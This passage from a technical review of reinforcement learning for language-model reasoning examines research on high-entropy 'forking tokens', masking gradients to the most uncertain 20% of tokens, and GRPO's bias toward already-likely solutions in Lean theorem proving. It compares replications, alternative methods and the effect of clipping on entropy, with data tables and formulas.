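The team gave AIME problems to Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, and calculated the entropy of over a million tokens in its responses. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the positions. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 nats means the likelier one has a probability of about 99.9%. Only a fifth of the positions had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

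They then averaged the entropy for each token that appeared more than 100 times. The tokens with the highest averages often link one step of reasoning to the next ("however", "because", "thus") or introduce an assumption ("suppose", "assume"). The tokens with the lowest averages are word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The same word can still have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another, because entropy is measured at each position in a text.

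Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and has written "There are 50 even numbers and 20 multiples of 5." It might continue with "Since", note that ten numbers belong to both groups, and arrive at 40. It might instead continue with "So", subtract 70, and wrongly arrive at 30. Or it might continue with "Alternatively" and count the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which also gives 40. If these three words have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy at this position is 1.08 nats. If the model chooses "Alternatively" and a few words later has written "numbers whose last", the next word is almost certain to be "digit".

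Wang and colleagues call tokens at high-entropy positions "forking tokens". In this example, RL could raise accuracy just by making "So" less likely, without changing how the model adds or subtracts.

### Changing the randomness at forks

To test whether forks matter, the team set one sampling temperature for positions where entropy was above 0.672 nats and another for all other positions, then varied one while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at forks reduced the average AIME score much more than lowering it elsewhere. Moderately raising it at forks improved the score, while raising it elsewhere gave much worse scores and could turn the output into nonsense.

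Because this is an intervention, it shows that randomness at uncertain positions affects accuracy. But part of the contrast follows from arithmetic. Halving the temperature turns a 60–40 choice into 69–31 but barely changes a 99.9% probability. Doubling the temperature lowers 99.9% to 96.9%. Across 1,000 such positions, the expected number of unlikely tokens rises from 1 to about 31, and one wrong digit can ruin a solution. The test involves no training, so it cannot show which tokens RL needs to update.

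This view helps explain why entropy bonuses work badly. Wang and colleagues point out that a uniform bonus also adds randomness at the many positions where the model should be certain. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that a 32-billion-parameter model's best average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 23.3% with an entropy bonus and 48.6% without one.

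### How training changes the pattern

Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO and had the final model answer six mathematics benchmarks. They then ran checkpoints from different stages of training over these responses and compared the 20% of positions where each had the highest entropy. The overlap with the base model was 98.7% after 112 steps, 93.0% after 160 and 86.7% at the end of training, after 1,360 steps. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 20%, so RL largely preserved the base model's pattern of certain and uncertain positions. But because all the checkpoints read the same text, the comparison does not measure how often each would have reached those positions when generating its own text.

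Entropy also rose most where it was already high and hardly moved where it was low. This is partly expected, because under the closed-form expression for entropy change given earlier, a small rise in the logit of the likelier token changes entropy about 14 times as much in a 60–40 choice as in a 99.9–0.1 one. The expression does not explain why entropy rose in these runs but fell towards zero in Cui and colleagues' runs. One obvious difference is clip-higher, which DAPO uses.

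### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The main experiment removes the gradients of low-entropy tokens. The model still writes whole responses and the checker still scores them. For each batch, the trainer then finds the threshold $\tau$ that separates the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy from the rest, and maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\mathbb{1}\big[H_{i,t}\ge\tau\big]\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)\right]$$

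The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for tokens at or above the threshold and 0 for the others. Apart from the indicator, this is DAPO's objective, with clipping limits of 0.2 below and 0.28 above. The denominator still includes every token, so the tokens at or above the threshold keep their usual weight.

Removing 80% of the tokens removes much less than 80% of the gradient. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) estimates a token's contribution by the size of its gradient at the model's output layer, which can be factored as

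$$G_t=\big\|\alpha_t\,(\mathbf e(y_t)-\pi_\theta)\,h_t^{\top}\big\|_F=|\alpha_t|\,\big\|\mathbf e(y_t)-\pi_\theta\big\|\,\big\|h_t\big\|$$

Here $\mathbf e(y_t)$ is a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, $h_t$ is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and $\alpha_t$ is a weight that depends on the advantage. If there are two possible tokens and the model samples one that has probability 0.999, the middle factor is 0.0014. For the likelier token in a 60–40 choice, it is 0.57, or 400 times as large. When the model samples an unlikely token at a confident position, however, the factor is about 1.4. *IIB-LPO* (2026) likewise reports that the most influential fifth of updates falls mainly on high-entropy tokens. This makes it less surprising that a model can do without the other 80%.

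Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems, with and without the mask. Accuracy is in per cent and length in tokens, both averaged over 16 responses per problem:

| Model and tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, all | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| 8B, top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| 14B, all | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
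| 14B, top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| 32B, all | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| 32B, top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

The mask barely changed the smallest model's accuracy and helped the two larger models. Most of the improvement was on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 11 points on AIME 2025, or about three more problems out of 30, but only 0.5 points on MATH-500 and 0.1 on Minerva. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The team suggest that larger models benefit more because they have the capacity to use the extra exploration, but three models from one family are not much evidence for a trend.

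The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well when trained on the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens as on all of them. The larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the least uncertain 80% made it much less accurate. This is informative because that 80% includes more than near-certain tokens. About 30% of all tokens have an entropy between 0.01 and 0.672 nats, a range that includes a 90–10 choice between two words.

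The benefit extended to programming, although the training data was mostly mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, the 32-billion-parameter models trained on the most uncertain 10% or 20% of tokens did better than the one trained on all tokens. The accuracy curves were noisy, so the team smoothed them before plotting.

The evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct responses from Qwen3-32B. The masked version then did better than the unmasked one, but both had low AIME scores, and Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing. It is also not a fully independent test, because the model had just been trained on Qwen's solutions.

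### Why the mask might help

The 8-billion-parameter result suggests that gradients from the top 20% of tokens alone give about the same gain as gradients from all tokens. The larger models did better with the mask than without it, so something about the other gradients must have been limiting their improvement.

Wang and colleagues think that the low-entropy tokens were reducing exploration. Until accuracy began to level off, policy entropy was higher when training used the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy than when it used the top 10%, the top 50% or all of them, and it was much lower with the bottom 80%. This fits the covariance formula, in which reinforcing already likely tokens reduces entropy. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that also fits. It classified each token's update by whether it should raise or lower entropy,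 and the updates that should raise it tended to occur at high-entropy positions. A mask that keeps those positions therefore probably keeps a disproportionate share of such updates.

The mask may therefore work by slowing the loss of entropy, much as KL-Cov does, rather than by assigning credit to the right tokens. Longer responses could also be part of the explanation, since average length rose by 24% to 61%, depending on the model. When the team raised the length limit for the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the mask from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its responses grew even longer and its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5% to 68.1%.

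Separating these explanations would require comparing masked and unmasked runs with similar entropy and response length. Another useful control, which the published variants do not include, would be a mask that keeps a random 20% of tokens. On average, it would preserve the direction of the full gradient and only add noise, so if it did as well as the entropy mask, the choice of tokens would matter less than it seems.

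Both the masked and the unmasked runs use clip-higher, which also complicates the result. Wang and colleagues observe that tokens whose probability has risen most within a batch tend to have high entropy. Clip-higher's looser upper limit allows these tokens to move further, so the mask might do less well with ordinary clipping.

Training only on the tokens the mask keeps can also change the model's behaviour at other tokens, because the model uses the same parameters at every token. An update at "Since", for example, can alter the digits that follow. The experiment therefore shows which tokens can supply the learning signal, but not where the model's behaviour changes. Token-swapping experiments address that question more directly.

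### Reruns by other teams

Three other teams have run the method as a baseline for their own. Huang and colleagues used several gradient steps per batch in some runs and only one in others, where clipping therefore never takes effect. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, moved the masking code into their own training system and tried it on three smaller models. The table gives average mathematics accuracy in per cent. The figures for Zhang and colleagues are unweighted means of their six scores.

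| Team | Model | Compared with | All tokens | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, several steps | Clip-higher | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, one step | GRPO | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, several steps | Clip-higher | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, one step | GRPO | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO | 32.3 | 32.5 |
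| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | DAPO | 37.3 | 37.1 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 18.5 | 17.9 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 29.1 | 29.9 |

Ignoring 80% of the tokens never lowered the score by more than 0.7 points, which is good evidence that the top 20% is enough. This also holds in the single-step runs, so it does not depend on clip-higher. The evidence that masking improves on full training is much weaker, since only one of the nine comparisons shows a gain of more than a point.

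The Qwen3-14B result is the hardest to reconcile with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who reported a 3-point gain with the same base model and training problems. Response length may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' masked model averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems, while Huang and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens in training. Lv and colleagues set the limit at 4,096, and in their runs the mask made responses slightly shorter. If the mask helps by encouraging longer reasoning, both limits were too low for it to do so. No one seems to have tested this directly.

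### Unlikely tokens

Other researchers accept that a few tokens matter most but doubt that entropy identifies them. Huang and colleagues look instead at the probability of the sampled token. If a model writes "wait" after giving it a probability of 5% and another word 95%, the entropy at that position is only 0.20 nats, well below the cut-off, even though "wait" may change the course of the solution.

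They compared the two measures on Qwen3-14B at the first step of training. The least probable 1% of tokens included many words such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps", while the 1% with the highest entropy were mostly items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. These results seem to differ from Wang and colleagues' word lists, but this may be because the lists were made differently. Wang and colleagues averaged over each token's occurrences in a finished reasoning model, while the new lists use single occurrences in a base model and a much stricter cut-off.

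Huang and colleagues argue that GRPO gradually eliminates these unlikely but useful words by penalising them when they appear in wrong answers. Their method, Lp-Reg, adds a KL penalty when a token meets three conditions: it is among the least probable in the batch (the bottom 1% for Qwen3-14B), its response has a negative advantage, and its probability is more than 2% of the most likely token's probability at that position. The last condition is meant to exclude noise. With one gradient step per batch, Lp-Reg reached 60.2% on Qwen3-14B, compared with 57.5% for the entropy mask. With several steps on Qwen2.5-32B, it scored slightly lower than the mask (50.6% versus 51.5%).

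When they instead protected the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, accuracy did not improve and entropy collapsed after an initial spike. This is evidence about which tokens need protection from penalties, not which should supply the gradients. The two methods may have overlapping effects, because a confident position falls below the mask's threshold, so an unlikely "wait" there gets no gradient and therefore no penalty.

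Lv and colleagues combine entropy and probability in one score, the relative surprisal index:

$$\text{RSI}_t=1+\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{H_t}$$

The score is zero when the sampled token is as surprising as the average for its position, negative when it is more surprising, and close to 1 for most tokens. The "wait" in the example scores about −14. Training only on tokens that scored between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95 improved on GRPO by 2 to 3 points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the lower limit eliminated the gain, so excluding extremely surprising tokens seems to matter as much as excluding predictable ones.

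However, the size of the improvement depends on tuning. The team chose a different upper limit for each model, and the gains at the other limits they tried ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points. They also used a fixed random seed.

### Planning phrases

A high-entropy token may not be a decision about how to solve the problem. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify such decisions by their function. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Any token inside one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", counts as a planning token, and all other tokens count as execution tokens.

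More than half of the planning tokens had high entropy (here, the top 30%), but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The rest may often be choices of wording that don't change the solution. The true share of planning tokens is probably higher than measured, because the list of phrases used to identify them is not exhaustive. Even so, the finding weakens the case that high-entropy tokens are forks in the reasoning, and the counting example at the start of this section may be less typical than it looks.

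The team's own method, HICRA, changes the advantage of a planning token from $A$ to $A+0.2|A|$. A planning token therefore gets 20% more reward in a correct response and 20% less penalty in a wrong one. On Qwen3-4B-Base, HICRA scored 31.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 24.9% for GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three benchmark scores rose by about 1 to 2 points, one barely changed and two fell. When half the responses in a group are correct, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, and HICRA changes them to +1.2 and −0.8 for planning tokens. Planning tokens then get an average bonus of 0.2 even if they do nothing for accuracy, so HICRA may help partly by encouraging more planning language of any kind.

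### A role for low-entropy tokens

Wang, Xu and colleagues also describe a first phase of training in which models mainly become more reliable at calculation and formatting. The perplexity of execution tokens, which is lower when the model assigns them higher probability, drops sharply during this phase. The diversity of planning phrases then rises, along with accuracy and response length. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models. This would fit the reruns, in which the two smallest models each scored about half a point lower with the mask, though differences that small could be chance.

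Some later methods therefore limit how far low-entropy tokens can move instead of ignoring them. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) treats them as carriers of factual knowledge and applies different clipping limits and KL penalties to high- and low-entropy tokens. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, warn that masking all low-entropy tokens may make training unstable. They keep these tokens in the gradient but add a KL penalty, which is stronger for those with high covariance. Wang and colleagues themselves say that their findings may not hold in every RLVR setting and that the best share of tokens may not always be 20%.

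## The view that updates favour answers that were already likely

The rank-bias view concerns whole responses rather than individual tokens. It holds that RL amplifies the correct answers a model already tends to give, at the expense of rarer correct answers that earn the same reward. The main evidence comes from He and colleagues, who worked in a setting where a lucky guess cannot be mistaken for a solution.

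### Theorem proving with a perfect checker

The team trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Given a theorem, the model writes a complete proof and earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Since Lean can find a valid proof among hundreds of attempts, pass@k at large $k$ matters more than accuracy on a single attempt.

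The starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on Lean code. The 9,600 training theorems came mostly from Lean Workbook, a large collection of problems translated automatically from ordinary mathematical language. The team chose theorems that an earlier search, using a great deal of computation, had proved, so few were beyond the model's reach. They kept another 200 for testing. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass through the training theorems, with 32 attempts at each and a KL coefficient of 0.02.

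Training substantially raised pass@$k$ for $k$ from 1 to 16. The advantage shrank as $k$ grew, and the starting model was ahead as $k$ approached 512. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing.

### Why rare solutions matter at large k

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, and that training multiplies this by $1+\varepsilon$. Pass@k then rises from $1-(1-p)^k$ to $1-(1-(1+\varepsilon)p)^k$. He and colleagues take $\varepsilon=0.2$, the usual clipping limit, which gives:

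| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@512, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| 1/32 | 3.1% → 3.8% | 100% → 100% |
| 1/128 | 0.8% → 0.9% | 98% → 99% |
| 1/512 | 0.20% → 0.23% | 63% → 70% |

For a small $\varepsilon$, the gain is about $\varepsilon kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is largest at $p=1/k$. Improving pass@512 therefore means raising the probability of solutions that turn up about once in 512 attempts, because further improvement on a problem the model already solves half the time has almost no effect on pass@512.

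The 20% is only an illustration. The default run took one gradient step per batch, so clipping never took effect. Rare proofs are also hard to reinforce for a reason unrelated to bias, which is that they are seldom sampled. If a model solves a theorem once in 512 attempts, a group of 32 contains a correct proof only about 6% of the time, so GRPO can rarely reinforce one in a single pass over the data.

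### The uplift rate

To find out which correct proofs GRPO had reinforced, the team took the samples for the first 800 training theorems and computed each proof's probability under the starting model and under the final one. The raw ratios had extreme outliers, so they used ranks. For each theorem, they sorted the 32 attempts from most to least likely under the starting model. The uplift rate at rank $j$ is the share of correct proofs at that rank that became more probable:

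$$u_j=\frac{\text{number of theorems } i \text{ in } C_j \text{ with } q_{ij}>p_{ij}}{\text{number of theorems in } C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is the set of theorems whose $j$-th most likely attempt is correct, and $p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ are the probabilities of that attempt for theorem $i$ under the starting and final models. If 200 theorems had a correct proof at rank 30 and the final model gave 10 of those proofs a higher probability, the uplift rate at that rank would be 5%.

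The rate was highest for the most likely proofs and fell steadily with rank. The rarest correct proofs almost never gained probability, and a proof that doesn't gain probability nearly always loses it. This can explain why pass@k declined at large $k$ instead of staying flat.

The uplift rate has some weaknesses. It records whether a probability rose but not by how much, and it compares the starting model with the final one, so it includes the effects of thousands of later theorems. It also ranks proofs of the same theorem against each other. A proof at rank 30 may belong to a theorem that the model proves most of the time, in which case losing it makes no difference at $k=512$. Because the probability of a proof is the product of its tokens' probabilities, long proofs tend to rank low, so the uplift rate cannot distinguish a bias against rare proofs from a bias against long ones.

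### The same bias with 128 actions

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the team found the same pattern in a toy problem where every response is a single action. The state $s$ is a list of ten numbers. Each of 128 actions has a hidden list of ten numbers, $v_a$, set at random and then left alone. An action earns a reward if its list matches the state well enough:

$$R_\tau(s,a)=\mathbb{1}\{s^{\top}v_a\ge\tau\}$$

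A higher threshold $\tau$ leaves fewer correct actions. He et al. trained a small neural network with GRPO for 200 steps at $\tau=1$, and pass@$k$ improved for every $k$ from 1 to 32. When they tested it at $\tau=4$ and $\tau=5$, pass@32 got worse as training went on, falling almost to chance in the hardest case.

Every action that passes at $\tau=5$ also passes at $\tau=1$, so these actions had always counted as correct in training, but training favoured other correct actions over them. The uplift rate was again higher for actions that were already likely. The toy problem has no text and no sequence of tokens, so rank bias does not depend on anything specific to language models.

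### A larger reward for rarer proofs

He and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser, but their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, works whatever the cause. It reduces the reward of a correct proof according to how likely the proof was:

$$r_i=R(x,y_i)\left(1-\beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right)$$

The most likely attempt has rank 0 and the least likely has rank $G-1$. With $G=32$ and $\beta_{\text{rank}}=0.25$, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely attempt and about 0.99 if it is the least likely, while a wrong proof still gets 0.

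GRPO then compares these rewards within the group, which gives the difference a larger effect than its size suggests. The table gives the advantages for two invented groups. In the first, only the most likely and least likely attempts are correct. In the second, every attempt is correct except one in the middle of the ranking.

| Correct attempts out of 32 | Ordinary GRPO, each correct proof | Unlikeliness reward, likeliest proof | Unlikeliness reward, rarest proof |
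|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.87 | +3.27 | +4.40 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −0.56 | +0.88 |

On easy theorems, where roughly 28 or more of the 32 attempts are correct, the likeliest correct proof earns less than the group's average reward, so training makes it less likely. He and colleagues write that correctness still determines the direction of every update because they skip groups in which all the original rewards were equal, but this isn't quite true under their own formula. Penalising correct proofs for being common may be part of why the method works, and it may also explain the small loss the team found at pass@1 and pass@2.

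### Extra passes over each batch

The team found another remedy, which was to make more gradient passes over each batch of samples. People rarely tune this setting. With several passes, the likely proofs soon reach the clipping limit and stop contributing to the gradient, so in later passes the gradient comes mostly from rare proofs that have not reached it.

Extra passes make training slower. Generating and checking a batch took about 120 seconds and each pass took about 70, so a step took about 190 seconds with one pass and about 330 with three. Training became unstable with four passes.

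### Theorems solved during training

The next table counts the training theorems for which at least one of the 32 attempts succeeded. The run covers each theorem once, so the model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it. The static model is the starting model with no training.

| Method | Passes per batch | KL coefficient | Theorems solved out of 9,600 | Gain over static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
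| Static model | none | none | 7,707 | |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 | 153 |
| Extra passes | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 | 301 |
| Extra passes | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 | 299 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 | 316 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 | 358 |

Default GRPO solved 8% of the theorems that the static model missed, and the best variant solved 19% (net of any losses). These figures probably understate the differences at the end of training, because they include the early steps, when all the models were close to the starting one. The gaps among the four variants are small, so chance could explain some of them.

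On the 200 test theorems, both remedies raised pass@k at large $k$. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because each theorem counts for half a percentage point and the pass@512 figures come from a single trial.

The uplift rates suggest that the remedies work in different ways. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes, rare correct proofs became more likely than common ones to gain probability. With extra passes alone, the bias toward common proofs remained, but training reinforced everything more strongly, so rare proofs gained too.

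In most runs, the number of distinct proofs per training step fell throughout training. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes, it fell at first and then recovered, perhaps because the method began to penalise the proofs that had become dominant. More passes also increased variety, although one might expect additional optimisation to reduce it further.

### A stronger KL penalty on its own

All four variants in the table also used a KL coefficient of 0.10, five times the default, so their gains might have come from the stronger penalty. To test this, He and colleagues ran a control that changed only the KL coefficient, raising it to 0.10.

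The stronger penalty stopped the decline at large $k$, but the model did little better there than the starting model because rare correct proofs still hardly ever gained probability, as the uplift rates show.

This experiment is the most informative in the paper because it separates two problems that a pass@k curve combines. Training can move a model so far from its starting point that it loses rare solutions, and the model can also fail to learn from the rare solutions it finds. A KL penalty helps with the first problem by keeping the model near its starting point, but it doesn't help with the second. A method that only preserves variety should therefore be able to maintain a model's coverage but not extend it.

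### The larger run

Finally, the team trained with the unlikeliness reward and two passes on 11,000 harder theorems. They compared the resulting model with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, DeepSeek's RL-trained version of the same starting model. They tested both on their held-out theorems and on miniF2F, a standard set of competition-level problems. Scores are in per cent, with a reported spread of up to 0.9 points.

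| Model | miniF2F, pass@32 | miniF2F, pass@128 | Held-out theorems, pass@32 | Held-out theorems, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.1 | 49.2 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek's RL model | 49.2 | 51.2 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| He and colleagues' model | 48.8 | 50.6 | 84.3 | 88.8 |

On miniF2F, the new model gains less than 2 points over the starting model, and DeepSeek's version scores slightly higher. On the held-out theorems, the new model is ahead by 1.3 points at pass@128.

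DeepSeek also trained its model with GRPO, without any correction for rank bias, yet that model beats the starting model at pass@128 on both sets, by 2.0 and 4.4 points. It is hard to say why this result differs, because DeepSeek has not released its training theorems. But GRPO evidently does not have to reduce coverage at $k=128$, even on this task.

### A second team on the same task

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the experiment with the same starting model and a similar set of theorems. They used a version of GRPO with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation, and went through the data about three times. The starting model overtook the trained one at about pass@16.

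They also tracked individual problems, which avoids the weakness of ranking proofs within a theorem. They sampled 256 attempts at each of 200 test theorems and classed a theorem as easy if at least 80% of attempts succeeded, medium if 20% to 80% did, hard if some but fewer than 20% did, and unsolved if none did.

| Before training | Number | After GRPO | After GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
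| Easy | 56 | 56 easy | 56 easy |
| Medium | 71 | 62 easy, 5 medium, 1 hard, 3 unsolved | 34 easy, 37 medium |
| Hard | 45 | 18 easy, 4 medium, 2 hard, 21 unsolved | 8 medium, 34 hard, 3 unsolved |
| Unsolved | 28 | 1 easy, 2 hard, 25 unsolved | 4 hard, 24 unsolved |

GRPO made almost half of the hard theorems easier for the model to prove, most of them dramatically so, but left it unable to prove almost half. Altogether, the model lost 24 theorems and gained 3, so the number it could prove at least once fell from 172 to 151.

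This supports the claim that GRPO loses rare solutions, but it also shows that GRPO doesn't always neglect them. For eighteen theorems, the model's success rate rose from below 20% to at least 80%. A success rate of 10% or 15% is high enough for training to regularly find correct proofs of similar theorems. The bias probably matters most at success rates well below that.

The strong KL penalty protected rare solutions by limiting every kind of change, which gave nearly the opposite result. The model lost 3 theorems and gained 4, but no hard theorem became easy and only about half as many medium ones did. This agrees with He and colleagues' control.

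The unlikeliness reward did less well in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments than in the original ones. It improved pass@1 but left pass@256 about the same as the starting model's. They therefore confirm that the reward prevents a loss of coverage, but not that it extends coverage much.

They also measured the variety of lemmas used in the proofs. Among the models they compared, those that used a wider variety generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. For one theorem they examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

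### Counting distinct solutions

The theorem-proving results come from one starting model. For informal mathematics, the best evidence is a count of distinct solutions by Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They took published models from before and after RL and sampled 256 responses to each competition problem. They then grouped responses whose text overlapped heavily, as measured by shared runs of characters, and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect responses. The figures are averages per problem, before and after RL:

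| Starting model | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect | AMC 2023, correct | AMC 2023, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 4.4 → 3.3 | 88.2 → 46.1 | 15.1 → 8.0 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 → 3.3 | 82.5 → 27.2 | 19.9 → 3.4 | 53.4 → 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.5 → 1.9 | 157.5 → 23.4 | 32.8 → 3.6 | 98.2 → 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 → 0.2 | 237.6 → 63.4 | 10.7 → 2.3 | 210.0 → 33.0 |

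(The paper's text describes Llama's correct solutions as expanding under RL, but its own figures show a fall.)

The number of distinct incorrect responses falls partly because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers to count. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the drop in distinct correct responses, because RL raises the number of correct responses, which on its own should increase the number of distinct ones. That number fell for every one of these models on both benchmarks. It also fell in programming, where the 7-billion-parameter model went from 23.6 distinct correct responses per problem to 5.8.

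Overlap in characters is a crude measure of whether two solutions differ. Two responses can use the same method in different words, and RL often makes a model's wording and layout more uniform, so the counts probably exaggerate the loss of methods. The counts also depend on how much overlap is required to treat two responses as the same solution. With a looser standard, the 7-billion-parameter model's count on AIME 2024 fell from 3.3 to 1.4 instead of from 7.3 to 3.3.

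The pattern is weaker when RL starts from a model that has already been trained on a stronger model's solutions. In nine such comparisons, the number of distinct correct responses fell in six and rose slightly in three. Two of the three rises came from a 14-billion-parameter model on benchmarks where RL had not improved its accuracy, so the training may have had little effect there. The third came from the ProRL model on AIME 2024, but the same model lost half of its distinct correct responses on AIME 2025.

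These counts show that RL narrows the range of correct answers, but they do not test rank bias directly, because Matsutani and colleagues did not check whether the solutions that vanished were rare before training. Any process that lowered the entropy of whole responses could produce similar counts. *ReCo* (2026) reports that GRPO can concentrate probability on responses that were already frequent under the base model. Reweighting to counteract this produced more varied correct responses and better pass@k at large $k$.

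### Longer reasoning

He and colleagues limited proofs to 512 tokens, which was enough for more than 99.5% of them. They acknowledge that GRPO may behave differently when models write long chains of reasoning, with plans, false starts and corrections. Two long responses are almost never identical, and each has a tiny probability, so it is less clear what "already likely" would mean for a particular response.

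In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, allowing up to 16,384 tokens in the coding runs. They then compared the probability of correct responses before and after training. Responses that were more likely at the start gained more, and this difference grew between steps 110 and 180. This suggests that rank bias can occur in longer reasoning and get worse as training continues.

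The evidence is limited, because Garg and colleagues present the result only as a graph, and the task was unusual. The model judged pairs of solutions instead of solving problems. It rated each solution from −2 to 2, and a correct judgement earned a reward of 1.0 if the ratings were far apart and 0.5 if they were close. If judgements with ratings far apart were also more likely at the start, GRPO would have favoured them for their higher reward, so the updates would have favoured likely answers even without rank bias.

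Their method, CoRPO, changes only the baseline. To get a positive advantage, a response must score above both its group's average and a fixed standard of correctness. Early in training, this makes penalties for wrong answers much more important than rewards for right ones. During that period, likely and unlikely correct responses gained by similar amounts. Repeating He and colleagues' measurement on long solutions to ordinary mathematics problems, with equal rewards for all correct answers, would be a cleaner test.

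## Whether entropy has to fall, and what makes it fall

When Cui and colleagues trained with standard clipping and no other measure to keep entropy up, policy entropy fell almost to zero in every run. Entropy rose in the runs reported in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which used clip-higher. The models became much more accurate in both cases, so the fall may come from the training setup rather than from learning the task.

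Becoming accurate requires only a small fall in entropy. The entropy of a whole response is the entropy of its final answer plus the remaining uncertainty about the working, given that answer. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so the answer's entropy is at most $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats. A response of 1,000 tokens at 0.3 nats per token has 300 nats, so becoming certain of the answer would remove at most 2.3% of the entropy. The necessary fall is probably larger, because avoiding mistakes also rules out some of the working, but this calculation doesn't imply that entropy has to approach zero.

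### How clipping moves entropy

Jaesung Park and colleagues analyse the recipe's contribution in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. For a token with advantage $A$ and probability ratio $\rho$, the slope of the clipped objective is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial\rho}=A+\max(-A,0)\,\mathbb 1[\rho<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}]-\max(A,0)\,\mathbb 1[\rho>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}]$$

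Without clipping, the slope would be $A$. The second term ("clip-low") cancels a penalty once the token's probability has dropped far enough, and the third ("clip-high") cancels a reward once it has risen far enough. Putting this slope in place of $A$ in the natural-gradient formula splits the entropy change into three parts:

$$\Delta H\approx\eta\Big(\mathbb E[A\,u]+\mathbb E\big[\max(-A,0)\,u\,\mathbb 1_{\text{low}}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\max(A,0)\,u\,\mathbb 1_{\text{high}}\big]\Big),\qquad u_a=-\log\pi_a-H$$

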